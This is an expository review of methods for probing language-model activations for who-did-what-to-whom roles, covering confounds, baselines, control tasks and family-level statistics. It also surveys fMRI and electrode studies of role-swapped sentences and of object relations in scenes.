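Researchers can check a set's balance without a language model by training the probe on a code for the nouns, their order, the voice or the sentence length instead of the activations. Each code should give 50% accuracy if the set is balanced for that feature. *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* extended the check to sex and recruitment site, predicting each from the brain data and then predicting alcohol misuse from each. A study of roles could likewise predict voice from the activations and role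 from voice. If voice can be predicted from the activations but role can't be predicted from voice, voice alone can't explain the probe's success.

Görgen and colleagues also report a case where a linear classifier relied on a difference in noise. They averaged 12 left-hand button presses per run but 3 right-hand ones. The classifier appeared to find information across much of the brain within two seconds of the press, before the blood-flow signal could have responded. Averaging activations over more tokens in one class than in the other could produce a similar false result when probing a language model.

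Unbalanced data can't always be repaired afterwards. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, predicted gender from the brain scans of 217 people and tried to rule out brain size as the explanation. For one type of scan, they dropped 46% of the participants to make brain size nearly unrelated to gender. A successful correction should have lowered the score, but it often rose. In a simulation chosen to show the effect clearly, accuracy rose from 58.9% to 80.1%. The classifier had misclassified 75% of the removed cases but only 20% of the remaining ones, so the balancing had mostly removed hard cases.

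They also tried regression, which subtracts the part of each voxel's value that brain size predicts. When they fitted it to all the data at once, accuracy fell below chance, and in a simulation without any signal it reached 0%. They recommend fitting the regression on the training folds and then applying it to the test fold, which solved the problem. Their worry about discarded cases applies mainly to sets that researchers filter from natural text, or thin out until the two labels match in plausibility or frequency. It matters less for a fully crossed set of sentences, which includes every combination from the start.

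### A code for roles that fails on new pairs

Failure on new pairs is weaker evidence than success, because a probe can fail even if the model encodes roles perfectly. The tensor product representation shows why. It has a vector $f$ for each filler and a vector $r$ for each role. To bind a filler to a role, it multiplies every number in $f$ by every number in $r$, which gives a table of products written $f \otimes r$. The code for a sentence is the sum of these tables:

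$$H = \sum_i f_i \otimes r_i.$$

For a small example, let the doctor be $(1,0)$, the lawyer $(0,1)$, the agent role $(1,0)$ and the patient role $(0,1)$. Leaving out the verb, the two sentences are

$$H_{\text{doctor helps}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad H_{\text{lawyer helps}} = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

If the four vectors were simply added instead, both sentences would give $(2,2)$ and nobody could tell who helped whom. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, raise this objection to the common idea that an activation is a plain sum of concepts. The tensor products they fitted to several language models captured most of the variation in the activations.

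Swapping the roles changes only the part of the code that concerns the two nouns, and the verb cancels:

$$\begin{aligned} H_1 - H_2 &= f_D \otimes r_{\text{ag}} + f_L \otimes r_{\text{pat}} - f_L \otimes r_{\text{ag}} - f_D \otimes r_{\text{pat}} \\ &= (f_D - f_L) \otimes (r_{\text{ag}} - r_{\text{pat}}). \end{aligned}$$

The difference between the roles is the same for every pair, but here it is multiplied by the difference between these particular nouns. A probe trained on many sentences about the doctor and the lawyer can use this product as its weights, and it will recognise who is the agent in further sentences about the two. Now apply the same weights to the author and the student. Swapping them changes the probe's score by

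$$(f_D - f_L)\cdot(f_A - f_S)\;\|r_{\text{ag}} - r_{\text{pat}}\|^2.$$

If the four nouns have unrelated vectors, this is zero. The probe then gives the same answer for both orders and scores 50%, even though the representations encode the roles perfectly.

The probe can do even worse when the test pair shares a noun with the training pair. Suppose the filler vectors are orthogonal and have length 1, and the probe is trained on the doctor and the lawyer, then tested on the lawyer and the student. Under the alphabetical labels, the lawyer takes the place that the doctor had in training. The product $(f_D - f_L)\cdot(f_L - f_S)$ equals −1, so the probe gets every answer wrong. Training on many overlapping pairs may hide the problem, because the probe can learn something like the alphabetical order of the nouns. That would help it with new pairings of those nouns but not with new nouns.

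It is better to ask a question with the same meaning in every family. One option is to ask which noun is the agent. For a tensor product, a linear probe can do this by unbinding. As long as the role vectors are linearly independent, there is a vector $u_{\text{ag}}$ whose product with the agent role is 1 and with every other role 0. Multiplying the sentence code by it leaves only the agent's filler:

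$$H u_{\text{ag}} = f_{\text{agent}}.$$

The probe then compares the result with a list of noun vectors. To test whether a noun $A$ is the agent, the researcher can also give the probe that noun's vector and compute the score $s = f_A \cdot H(u_{\text{ag}} - u_{\text{pat}})$. If all filler vectors have length 1, the score is positive when $A$ is the agent and negative when $A$ is the patient. This works for nouns that never occurred in training, provided their vectors come from other sentences.

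Another option is to read the activation at a single noun and label that noun "agent" or "patient". In models that can't attend to later tokens, this has to be the second noun, because the activation at "doctor" in "The doctor…" can't depend on whether "helped" or "was helped by" follows. If the set contains only actives and passives, the second noun is the agent exactly when the sentence is passive, so the probe can label it correctly just by detecting "by". Adding object clefts makes that insufficient, because in "It was the lawyer that the doctor helped" the second noun is the agent and there is no "by".

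### Baselines and what they rule out

A score is more informative next to comparison scores obtained with the same folds.

| Comparison | What the researcher changes | What a high comparison score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | Uses the text without a model | The vocabulary reveals the label |
| Static embeddings | Uses one fixed vector per word | Word meaning, or word order if kept, is enough |
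| Untrained model | Sets the weights to random values | The architecture is enough without learning |
| Shuffled labels | Flips labels at random within families | The split or the analysis leaks the answer |
| Random subspaces | Uses random directions, equal in number | The directions found are nothing special |
| Control task | Gives each word a random label | The probe can memorise words |

Averaged static embeddings ignore word order, so they score 50% on role-swapped pairs, as word counts do. Concatenating the vectors in order gives a stronger baseline because it adds noun position, and a linear probe can reach 75% using position and voice together.

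Probes often score surprisingly well on untrained models. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed ELMo, a 2018 language model, for parts of speech. A linear probe reached 96.6% accuracy on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on a network with random weights that received ELMo's word vectors as input. Random weights still mix information about words and their positions, so an untrained transformer could pass some tests of word order.

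Shuffling labels within families keeps the words, class sizes and folds unchanged. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used a version of this control for probes that predicted whether patching in an activation from a model's chain of reasoning would succeed. Patches from early in the chain succeeded more often, so the probes could have relied on position. To test this, the paper shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers examined in the main text beat this control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone can't explain their success.

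For role-swapped pairs, shuffling the labels can also reveal a badly chosen label. If a coin toss decided which noun of each pair is "noun A", shuffling only repeats the coin toss, so the real and shuffled tasks are equally hard on new pairs. A good score on only one of them would be luck.

A researcher who claims to have found the few directions that encode a relation should compare them with random subspaces. Projecting a 4,096-dimensional vector onto ten random directions keeps on average 0.24% of its squared length. If the noise is equal in all directions, this shrinks the distance between two classes, measured in standard deviations of the noise, by a factor of about 20. Classes that were 60 standard deviations apart are then still 3 apart, which is enough for 93% accuracy. A high score in a ten-dimensional subspace is therefore weak evidence for the claim unless random ten-dimensional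 subspaces score lower. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the random subspaces should also match the variance of the tested subspace.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure how easily a probe can memorise words. For their part-of-speech task, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random, and the word kept this tag wherever it occurred. A probe can learn such a task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined

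$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network gained only 0.1 points on the real task but was much better at memorising. Dropout, which restrains a network by randomly switching off some of its units during training, didn't reliably help, but cutting the hidden units to ten did. The first layer had higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggested that probes on the first layer made more use of word identity. The untrained network was nearly as accurate as the second layer, but its selectivity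 was only 20.6.

Some brain-imaging studies use a similar control. In *Exploring the link between anticipatory outcome encoding in the brain*, four geometric shapes led to pictures of houses and four others to pictures of faces, so a classifier for the expected picture might have relied on the shapes instead. The researchers regrouped the shapes so that each group had equal numbers of houses and faces, of left and right responses, and of high and low rewards. A classifier could then tell the groups apart only by the shapes themselves.

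A probe for a relation can have positive selectivity even if it uses only the nouns, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* is too generous in treating high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. In the cup-and-table set, the containers probably resemble one another in the model's embeddings. A probe could then separate containers from furniture using very few directions, but to fit random labels it would have to tell individual containers apart. The real labels would be easier to fit, so selectivity would be positive.

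*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raised a different objection after posing the task to the model in a prompt instead of training a classifier on its activations. The method reached 74.48% accuracy on the random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real ones. That gap would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the study's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper concluded that random labels don't guarantee that only the probe can learn the task. That seems right, since a model that encodes word identity already provides part of what the task requires.

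The size of the gap between the probes also depends on the formula used to compare each probe with its control. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), which probed models for geography, averaged its control over ten random shuffles and, for its regression tasks, reported the proportion of the control error that the real probe removes. Applying this formula to the table above gives 0.90 for the linear probe and 0.63 for the large network. The order is the same, but the difference looks smaller than the one between 26.0 and 4.5.

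In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel and colleagues disagreed with the preference for simple probes. They treated probing as estimating the mutual information between activations and labels. A weak probe underestimates this information, so they trained 50 networks for each estimate and kept the best. They then compared the result with one obtained by replacing the activations with fixed, context-free word vectors, rather than by randomising the labels. According to *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020), changing the labels and changing the representations are equivalent as long as the change is random. The main remaining disagreement is therefore over the choice of probe.

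A good reason to prefer a linear probe for roles is that it can't combine position and voice itself. The words and their order already determine the agent, so a strong enough probe could work it out from a list of static embeddings. Its success would show that the activations preserve the sentence, but not that the model had combined position and voice.

As a compromise, Voita and Titov's *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. In one version, the probe trains on a small batch, predicts the labels of the next one, and then adds that batch to its training data. Each label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. A guess between two labels takes 1 bit, and a correct prediction at 90% confidence takes 0.15. A probe that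 learns a rule that works for all nouns soon needs few bits per label, but one that memorises nouns needs about a bit for every new noun. On a balanced set, each batch should consist of whole families.

Testing on held-out words makes the control task largely unnecessary. As Hewitt and Liang note, a probe can't beat chance on the control task for words that were missing from its training data. If every noun in the test is new and there are two labels, the control score is therefore 50%, and selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus 50 points. Control tasks remain useful when the test reuses words from training, because they show how much the probe could have memorised.

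### Counting families instead of sentences

Suppose that a probe gets 60% of 400 sentences right, and that these come from 50 families of eight. Treating every sentence as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 65%, clearly above chance. But sentences in a family share their nouns and often their errors. If the correlation between two results from the same family is $\rho$ and each family has $m$ sentences, the effective number of observations is

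$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, the 400 sentences are worth about 89 independent ones, and the interval widens to 50% to 70%.

The results within a role-swapped pair can also be negatively correlated. A probe that always picks the doctor gets one item right and the other wrong, so it scores exactly 50% on every pair. It is safest to compute one score per family and base the confidence interval on the spread of these scores. If the same few nouns recur in many families, even the families aren't independent, and the researcher should also check whether the result depends on any single noun.

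To test significance, the researcher can flip the labels of whole pairs at random and repeat the complete cross-validation each time. The p-value is the share of labelings, including the real one, that give an accuracy at least as high as the real one does. With $n$ pairs there are $2^n$ labelings, but flipping all labels at once doesn't change the accuracy, so the smallest possible p-value is $2^{1-n}$. With four pairs, the p-value can't be lower than 0.125, however many sentences the researcher writes about each pair. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least six pairs.

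## What has brain imaging found when sentences keep their words and swap their roles?

"The grandfather kicked the baby" and "The baby kicked the grandfather" use the same words but describe different events. English speakers understand the difference, so their brains must represent it somehow, and researchers want to know where and in what form. Role-swapped sentences suit this question because a brain area that responds only to the words will respond to both sentences alike.

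### One set of words, two events

Frankland and Greene (2015), in *An architecture for encoding sentence meaning in left mid-superior temporal cortex*, scanned people with functional MRI while they read such sentences in active and passive form:

- The grandfather kicks: "The grandfather kicked the baby", "The baby was kicked by the grandfather".
- The baby kicks: "The baby kicked the grandfather", "The grandfather was kicked by the baby".

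The researchers treated the active and passive versions of an event as the same and searched for brain regions where a classifier could tell the two events apart. As with the four sentences about the doctor and the lawyer, the classifier could not identify the event from content words, noun order or voice alone.

The search led to the left mid-superior temporal cortex (lmSTC), a strip of cortex at about the height of the ear. Classifiers there were right about 57% of the time, against a chance level of 50%. Readers themselves almost never confuse the two events, but even a clear neural code could give a low score, because each voxel pools the activity of a very large number of neurons and the scanner adds noise. Only the balance of the sentences and folds, not the size of the score, excludes a linear rule based on position and voice.

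The researchers also looked at the amygdala, which is involved in emotional reactions. It responded more strongly to sentences in which the grandfather kicked the baby than to sentences in which the baby kicked the grandfather, and activity patterns in the lmSTC predicted this response. The word "baby" can't explain the difference, because it occurs in both sentences. Decoding alone could not show that other parts of the brain use the information in the lmSTC. This link suggests that they do, but it is only a correlation. A second region, near the right insula, distinguished the events about as well but didn't predict the amygdala's response, so the researchers gave it less weight. That may be too strict, since an area could represent roles without sending anything to the amygdala.

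### Naming the agent and the patient

Frankland and Greene's second experiment tested whether classifiers could identify which of four nouns was the agent and which was the patient. Lalisse and Smolensky (2021) describe the design in *Distributed neural encoding of binding to thematic roles*, a later reanalysis of the data. Twenty-five people read sentences made from four nouns (man, girl, dog, cat) and five verbs (chased, scratched, bumped, approached, blocked). Every noun acted on every other noun with every verb, giving 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 events, and each person read each event six times. Frankland and Greene trained the classifiers on four verbs and tested them on the fifth, so a pattern specific to "the dog chased" would not help with "the dog blocked".

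Chance is 25%, but a classifier can beat that without any information about roles. The table shows the accuracy a classifier would reach in hypothetical noise-free brain regions if half of the sentences were passive.

| What the region encodes | Accuracy for agents | Accuracy for patients |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the nouns | 25% | 25% |
| Which two nouns are present | 50% | 50% |
| Which noun comes first | 50% | 50% |
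| Only the agent | 100% | 33% |
| Only the patient | 33% | 100% |

If a region encodes only which nouns are present, the classifier can narrow the choice to two and guess. The 33% arises because nobody in these sentences chases themselves, so knowing the agent leaves three of the four possible patients. In real scans, noise pulls all of these figures close to 25%, but word identity and noun order would still raise both columns equally. Evidence for roles therefore has to come from a difference between the columns.

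Frankland and Greene reported that classifiers decoded agents but not patients in one area of the lmSTC, and patients but not agents in a neighbouring area. Frankland's doctoral thesis, *Man Bites Dog* (Frankland, Greene and colleagues, 2015), places the agent area on the upper bank of the superior temporal sulcus, a long groove in the temporal lobe, and the patient area on the side of the ridge above it. Frankland and Greene compared the two areas to a computer's data registers, which hold the current values of variables. When someone reads that the dog chased the man, the agent register would hold "dog" and the patient register "man".

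The balance between the two voices is less clear. Lalisse and Smolensky describe actives and passives as equally frequent, but Frankland and Greene, in *A representational asymmetry for composition in the human left-middle temporal gyrus* (2019), say the voice was chosen at random. Random choice leaves some participants with more actives than passives. For them, a region that encodes only the first noun would give higher accuracy for agents than for patients. Others would have the opposite imbalance, so the effect should largely cancel across 25 people.

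### Two registers or a shared code?

Lalisse and Smolensky asked whether the two roles really occupy separate voxels. They assumed that the brain's pattern for a sentence is a sum of one pattern for each filler in its role, as in the tensor product representation. For a cat as agent and a dog as patient, the overlap between the two patterns is

$$(f_{\text{cat}} \otimes r_{\text{ag}})\cdot(f_{\text{dog}} \otimes r_{\text{pat}}) = (f_{\text{cat}}\cdot f_{\text{dog}})\,(r_{\text{ag}}\cdot r_{\text{pat}}).$$

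With separate registers, the role vectors could be $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the overlap is zero. With role vectors such as $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$, both roles use the same voxels and the overlap can be nonzero. Both fillers are still recoverable because these vectors are linearly independent.

A classifier that decodes one role at a time can't easily distinguish these possibilities. If the patient changes from trial to trial and the classifier doesn't account for it, the changes act as noise and could hide a weak agent signal in a region that mainly represents patients. Lalisse and Smolensky therefore compared a regression model that predicted the scan from a single role with one that predicted it from both. To decode the agent of "The dog was chased by the man", they gave the second model the true patient and used it to predict four patterns, one for each possible agent. They then chose the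 agent whose predicted pattern correlated best with the actual scan. If the region represents only agents, adding the patient should not improve decoding.

They concluded that the codes for agents and patients overlap. However, an improvement from adding the other role is not enough to demonstrate binding, because it would also occur in a region that represented only which two nouns were present. Knowing both nouns and which one is the patient is enough to identify the agent.

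Lalisse and Smolensky's models of single roles cast doubt on the original result. In the supposed agent area, the models decoded neither agents nor patients significantly, and accuracy was the same for both. In the patient area, they decoded patients (p < 0.01) but not agents. They decoded agents only when the voxels of both areas were combined (p < 0.05). Lalisse and Smolensky called their analysis exploratory and did not correct for the number of tests. They also used a different method from the original study, so their results don't refute it, though the finding for the patient area held up better than the one for the agent area.

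### An agent in general or a chaser in particular

A brain could represent "woman as agent" the same way whether she chases, approaches or attacks someone. It could also represent "woman as chaser" separately. Frankland and Greene (2020), in *Two Ways to Build a Thought*, called these broad and narrow roles. Broad roles make it easy to generalise to a new verb, while narrow roles keep more detail about the event, since a chasing woman looks different from a climbing one.

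The researchers recruited 55 people and analysed data from 48, after excluding five for poor comprehension and two for moving too much. The sentences combined six animals (moose, cow, hog, crow, goose, hawk) with eight verbs to describe 240 events, and each participant saw every event once. Web searches returned none of the sentences, so the participants had probably never seen them before. The researchers used encoding models, which work in the opposite direction to decoding by predicting each voxel's signal as a weighted sum of features of the sentence. They fitted the weights on 200 sentences and tested the predictions on the remaining 40.

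Their full model had 158 features, including words, grammatical positions and both kinds of role. Across the whole brain, it significantly predicted activity in one cluster, in the anterior-medial prefrontal cortex behind the forehead (corrected p = 0.0001). The words alone might have explained this result, so the researchers ran a second test on 120 role-swapped pairs, such as "the crow surprised the moose" and "the moose surprised the crow". They compared the measured activity with the model's predictions for both sentences in each pair. A model with only word features would score 50%. Activity in the prefrontal region did distinguish the paired sentences. The researchers had selected this region using the same people's data, so the second test was not completely independent of the first.

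They then split the model into three parts and compared them in the prefrontal region, the lmSTC and the hippocampus, which is important for memory:

- A model with 6 features recorded only which animals were present.
- A model with 24 features recorded broad roles, such as "cow as agent".
- A model with 96 features recorded narrow roles, such as "cow as chaser".

The regions differed in which model worked best, F(4, 188) = 7.84, p < 0.00001. Narrow roles predicted activity in the prefrontal region, and broad roles did so in the lmSTC. Part of the hippocampus also distinguished narrow roles, but there, sentences that shared one, such as two sentences about a chasing cow, had especially dissimilar patterns. The researchers suggested that this helps to keep similar memories apart. Each narrow role appears in only five of the 240 sentences, while each broad role appears in 20. The narrow model's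 weaker performance in the lmSTC could therefore partly reflect a lack of training data, but that can't explain its success in the prefrontal cortex.

### Roles or grammatical positions?

Passives separate the agent from the first noun, but the agent is still the underlying grammatical subject. In "The baby was kicked by the grandfather", the grandfather would be the subject if the sentence were active. Half of the verbs in the 2020 study described mental states, which allowed a further comparison between subjects that play different roles in the event. The hawk is the subject of both "The hawk frightens the moose" and "The hawk notices the moose", but the moose undergoes the change in the first sentence and the hawk does in the second.

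Frankland and Greene tested whether activity in the lmSTC could be predicted by grouping the nouns in three ways: by order of appearance, by underlying subject and object, and by role in the event. Only the last grouping significantly predicted activity. They found a cluster of 29 voxels for agents and causes of an experience (p = 0.015) and one of 18 voxels for patients and people or animals having an experience (p = 0.042). *Man Bites Dog* likewise reports that activity in the areas depends on roles in the event rather than on grammar. Comparing these groupings is the right way to rule out word order, but the second cluster only just reached significance. A significant result for one grouping and not for another is also weaker evidence than a significant difference between them.

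Frankland and colleagues also tested whether brain areas represented the sound or the meaning of the animals' names. Each similar-sounding pair ("hog" and "hawk", "cow" and "crow", "moose" and "goose") contained one mammal and one bird. If an area represented sound, the two names in a pair would produce similar activity patterns, and if it represented meaning, the mammals' patterns would resemble one another. They found no positive evidence for either. They suggested that the lmSTC may use a compressed code that keeps the fillers distinct without preserving their similarities. A weak signal could also explain the result, because similarities between nouns are harder to detect than the nouns themselves.

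### Is the patient closer to the verb?

Many linguists think that a verb is more closely connected to its patient than to its agent. The meaning of "cut", for example, depends more on whether someone cuts bread or a budget than on who does the cutting. In their 2019 report, Frankland and Greene looked for the same asymmetry in the brain. They reanalysed the data from the 25 people, this time training and testing each classifier on a single verb. Each classifier could therefore learn a pattern for "dog as the one chased" without having to generalise to "dog as the one blocked".

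In the left middle temporal gyrus, just below the superior temporal cortex, the researchers decoded patients but not agents. The difference was significant when they located the area in 24 participants and measured it in the remaining one, repeating this for each participant (t(24) = 2.5, p = 0.02). The sentences drew agents and patients from the same four nouns, so the nouns themselves can't explain the difference.

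The data from the 48 readers gave only partial support. A model that combined verb-specific patients with general agents predicted activity nearby (p = 0.015), and the reverse combination did not. But the two models did not differ significantly when compared directly (t = 1.26, p = 0.21). The difference corresponds to a standardised effect of about 0.18. If that is the true effect size, a new study would need roughly 240 participants for an 80% chance of detecting it. The model with verb-specific patients alone also failed in the second dataset, which the researchers found somewhat surprising.

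### Videos, speech and electrodes

*Neural encoding of semantic structures during sentence production* (Giglio, Hagoort and Ostarek, 2024) summarises a study by Wang and colleagues (2016) that tested roles with videos instead of sentences. People watched actions such as a rabbit punching a monkey, and a classifier could tell from activity in the left middle temporal gyrus whether the rabbit was the agent or the patient. Frankland and Greene had instead fixed the role and decoded which character filled it. Recognising the rabbit doesn't reveal its role, but the agent and patient also move differently in a video, a cue that is absent from written sentences.

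Giglio and colleagues studied speaking. They tested 40 Dutch speakers and excluded two from the analysis. In each trial, participants read a sentence one word at a time, at 150 milliseconds per word, did a short number task, and then said the sentence aloud from memory. The number task was meant to make them rebuild the sentence from its meaning instead of repeating its sound. The 252 sentences used 16 verbs and 16 nouns, half naming athletes and half naming musicians. Half of the sentences were passive, and each noun was the agent as often as the patient. If a speaker made a mistake but still used nouns and a verb from the set, the researchers analysed what the person had said.

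Giglio and colleagues found information about sentence meaning in a large network of left frontal, parietal and temporal areas, with a similar distribution when people read the same sentences. Among individual language areas, the left inferior frontal gyrus contained information about roles in a specific kind of event beyond what the words provided. Frankland and Greene linked these narrow roles to a different prefrontal area. The studies also defined their features differently. Giglio and colleagues grouped the nouns and verbs into categories, so a role might be "musician as agent" instead of "violinist as agent".

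Electrodes on the brain's surface give much better timing than MRI. In *Decoding words during sentence production*, ten surgical patients named pictures of six characters, including a ninja, a nurse and a chicken, and then described scenes aloud. The researchers trained classifiers on the picture naming, where the characters have no roles, and used them to detect the same words in the descriptions. In passives, unlike actives, both nouns remained detectable throughout the sentence. The inferior frontal gyrus mostly carried the subject, and the neighbouring middle frontal gyrus carried the other noun.

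Passives alone can't show whether this pattern is a spatial code for subjects and objects, as the paper describes it. In "Frankenstein is being hit by Dracula", Frankenstein is the subject, the patient and the first noun, and any of these properties could matter. Passives produced significantly more detections of a word while the speaker was saying the other one (p < 0.001 for both subjects and objects), but this result deserves some caution because the test counted 1,280 classifiers from only ten people. Many differed only in which 50-millisecond window they used, so they are no more independent than sentences from the same stimulus family.

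### Language areas or the demands of the task?

The language network is a group of frontal and temporal areas, mainly on the left, that respond during both reading and listening. Researchers dispute whether different regions within it process grammar and meaning. In *Distributed Sensitivity to Syntax and Semantics throughout the Language Network*, Shain, Kean and colleagues measured each participant's network individually and found sensitivity to both throughout it. If they are right, an analysis that finds role information in one small patch may have detected only the part of a widespread signal that happened to pass the significance threshold.

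The two findings can both be true, because an area may respond more strongly to a grammatical sentence than to a list of words and yet contain no information about which noun is the agent. Frankland and Greene tested for that information. Their map may be imprecise, because they aligned everyone's brain to a common template, and people's brains differ in shape and in the location of functional areas. Averaging can therefore blur two neighbouring areas together or shift the border between them, and the combined agent and patient areas have a volume of only 2.2 cubic centimetres, equivalent to a ball about 1.6 centimetres across. Researchers would have to map the language network in each participant and test the same person on the role-swapped sentences to settle whether these areas belong to it.

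If areas near the lmSTC distinguish agents from patients in videos without any words, they may represent events in general. Frankland and Greene cite evidence that damage to the lmSTC impairs tasks that require people to assign roles, and Giglio and colleagues describe such impairments for both language and concepts. These impairments suggest that the region matters for understanding roles, but lesions are usually much larger than the areas in dispute, so they can't distinguish between those areas.

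The tasks may also have encouraged readers to keep the roles in mind. In the 2020 study, participants had to remember each sentence for a few seconds, and after a third of the sentences they answered questions such as "Was the moose approached by something?" Giglio and colleagues asked questions such as "Who kicked?" on some trials. A region could therefore contain role information because readers were preparing to answer, even if it played no part in understanding the sentence. Functional MRI is too slow to separate understanding from preparation easily. Lalisse and Smolensky, for example, used scans averaged over the 7.5 seconds after the sentence disappeared. Repeating the experiments with the same sentences but an unrelated task, such as detecting a change in text colour, would show how much of the signal depends on the questions.

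### What an effect of one percentage point can support

According to Lalisse and Smolensky, decoding in the original agent and patient areas exceeded chance by no more than 1%. With 360 trials per person, one percentage point means 3.6 additional correct answers. If the trials are independent, a single participant's accuracy has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{360}} \approx 2.3 \text{ percentage points},$$

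so the effect is invisible in any one person. Averaging over 25 people reduces the standard error to 0.46 points. A true effect of one point would then pass a one-sided test at the 5% level about 70% of the time, before any correction for searching many locations. It is harder still to show that an area represents agents better than patients. If the true accuracies are 26% and 25%, the difference would be significant in fewer than half of such studies. A failure to decode patients in the agent area is thus weak evidence that the area contains no information about them.

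Replication is the best way to tell whether a small effect is real. Frankland and Greene report that they replicated the second experiment with a subset of the 48 readers, and *Man Bites Dog* also describes a replication of the layout. But these publications share readers. The 2015 paper, the 2019 report and the 2021 reanalysis all use data from the 25 readers. The replication, the second half of the 2019 report and the 2020 paper use data from the 48 readers. Agreement between these publications is therefore often agreement between different analyses of the same scans.

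Frankland and Greene also used only four or six nouns, all of which appeared in both the training and the test data. The results therefore can't show whether the role codes extend to new nouns, which is a standard test for language models. Asyraff, Lemarchand and Tamm (2021) kept the event and changed the words, with sentences such as "The student considered the problem" and "The issue was pondered by the pupil". As with the held-out wordings for "in" and "on", a classifier could still rely on similar meanings, here those of "student" and "pupil". Swapping the roles would remove that shortcut, but it would turn these sentences into nonsense, such as "The problem considered the student".

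## What has brain imaging found when pictures keep their objects and change how they relate?

Sentences describing a coin in a box and the same coin on the box name the same objects but still differ in the relation word, "in" or "on". Photographs of the two scenes contain no such word. They do contain other cues to the relation, because two objects can't change how they relate without also changing their position, overlap or posture.

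### Exchanging two objects or separating them

The closest visual equivalent of a role-swapped pair is a scene in which two objects trade places. *Neural encoding of relative position* (Hayworth, Lescroart and Biederman, 2011) used scenes such as an elephant above a bus in four experiments that relied on adaptation. A brain area usually responds less when the same picture reappears, and if its response recovers after a change, it is sensitive to whatever changed. The experiments compared swapping the objects with physically equivalent shifts that left the same object on top.

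If an area registers only which objects are present, its response should not recover after either the exchange or the shift. If it registers where each object is on the screen, its response should recover equally after both. In the front part of the lateral occipital complex (LOC), an area important for recognising shapes, the response recovered more after the exchange. Hayworth and colleagues concluded that the area encodes spatial relations explicitly. But an exchange may be more noticeable than a shift, and the extra attention could also raise the response.

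Other studies compare pictures of objects interacting with pictures of the same objects side by side. Kim and Biederman (2010), in *Where Do Objects Become Scenes?*, used pairs such as a bird perched on a birdhouse, and found that the LOC, an area for recognising objects, responded more strongly when the objects interacted. This is consistent with *The Processing Stages for Social Interaction Recognition* (2026), which found that people take about as long to categorise objects as to categorise the relations between them, and suggests that the two processes occur together.

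*The effects of spatial relations and motion information in social scene perception* (2025) used pairs of human bodies in profile. Flipping each body horizontally turned 32 face-to-face pairs into 32 back-to-back pairs. The study mapped the brain areas that responded more strongly to facing pairs, and the map for still bodies overlapped with the map for moving bodies shown as points of light.

A brain area can respond more strongly to interacting objects without distinguishing one interaction from another, such as pushing from pulling. Testing whether it makes that distinction requires pattern decoding.

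### Comparing a pair with the average of its parts

Baldassano, Beck and Fei-Fei (2016), in *Human–Object Interactions Are More than the Sum of Their Parts*, trained classifiers to distinguish people riding horses from people playing guitars. In these pictures, as in the sentences about cups and tables, the object is always enough to identify the action. They therefore tested whether the response to a person with an object differed from the average of the responses to the person alone and the object alone.

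The average of the responses to each object alone is a sensible baseline. *Recent advances in understanding object recognition in the human brain* (Wardle and Baker, 2020) reports that the response to a pair of objects is often close to this average. Something similar holds for whole scenes. *Constructing scenes from objects in human occipitotemporal cortex* (MacEvoy and Epstein, 2011) compared four kinds of scene with objects typical of them. It could categorise a kitchen from the LOC's responses to isolated objects, such as an oven and a fridge.

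Let $p_k$ be the response to the person in action $k$, $o_k$ the response to the object, and $c_k$ whatever their combination adds. The response to the pair is then

$$x_k = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_k + o_k) + c_k.$$

A linear classifier with weights $w$ separates two actions by the difference

$$w\cdot(x_1-x_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,w\cdot(p_1-p_2) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,w\cdot(o_1-o_2) + w\cdot(c_1-c_2).$$

If the researcher trains the classifier on real pairs and tests it on averages of the isolated responses, the last term is missing from the test data. A drop in accuracy therefore suggests that the classifier was using something absent from the isolated responses.

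The first experiment, with ten people, also included pairs that the researchers had pasted together without an interaction. They looked at the LOC and the extrastriate body area (EBA), which responds strongly to bodies. Classifiers trained on the pasted pairs worked well on the averages in both areas. In the EBA, the classifier trained on real interactions did not beat chance on the averages, and its accuracy dropped significantly (p = 0.005). But a rider sits differently from the people in the isolated pictures, so the classifier may have been using posture.

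The second experiment removed this difference. Twelve people saw photographs of someone pushing a shopping cart, pulling luggage, using a computer or using a typewriter. They also saw the person and the object cut out of the same photographs, so posture was identical in both versions. The table shows which pictures a classifier trained on the full interactions could sort into the four actions better than chance.

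| Area | Full interaction | Object alone | Person alone | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOC | yes | yes | no | yes, but worse than the full interaction |
| EBA | yes | no | yes | yes, with no significant drop |
| Posterior superior temporal sulcus | yes | no | no | no |
| Rear of the parahippocampal place area | yes | yes | no | yes, with no significant drop |

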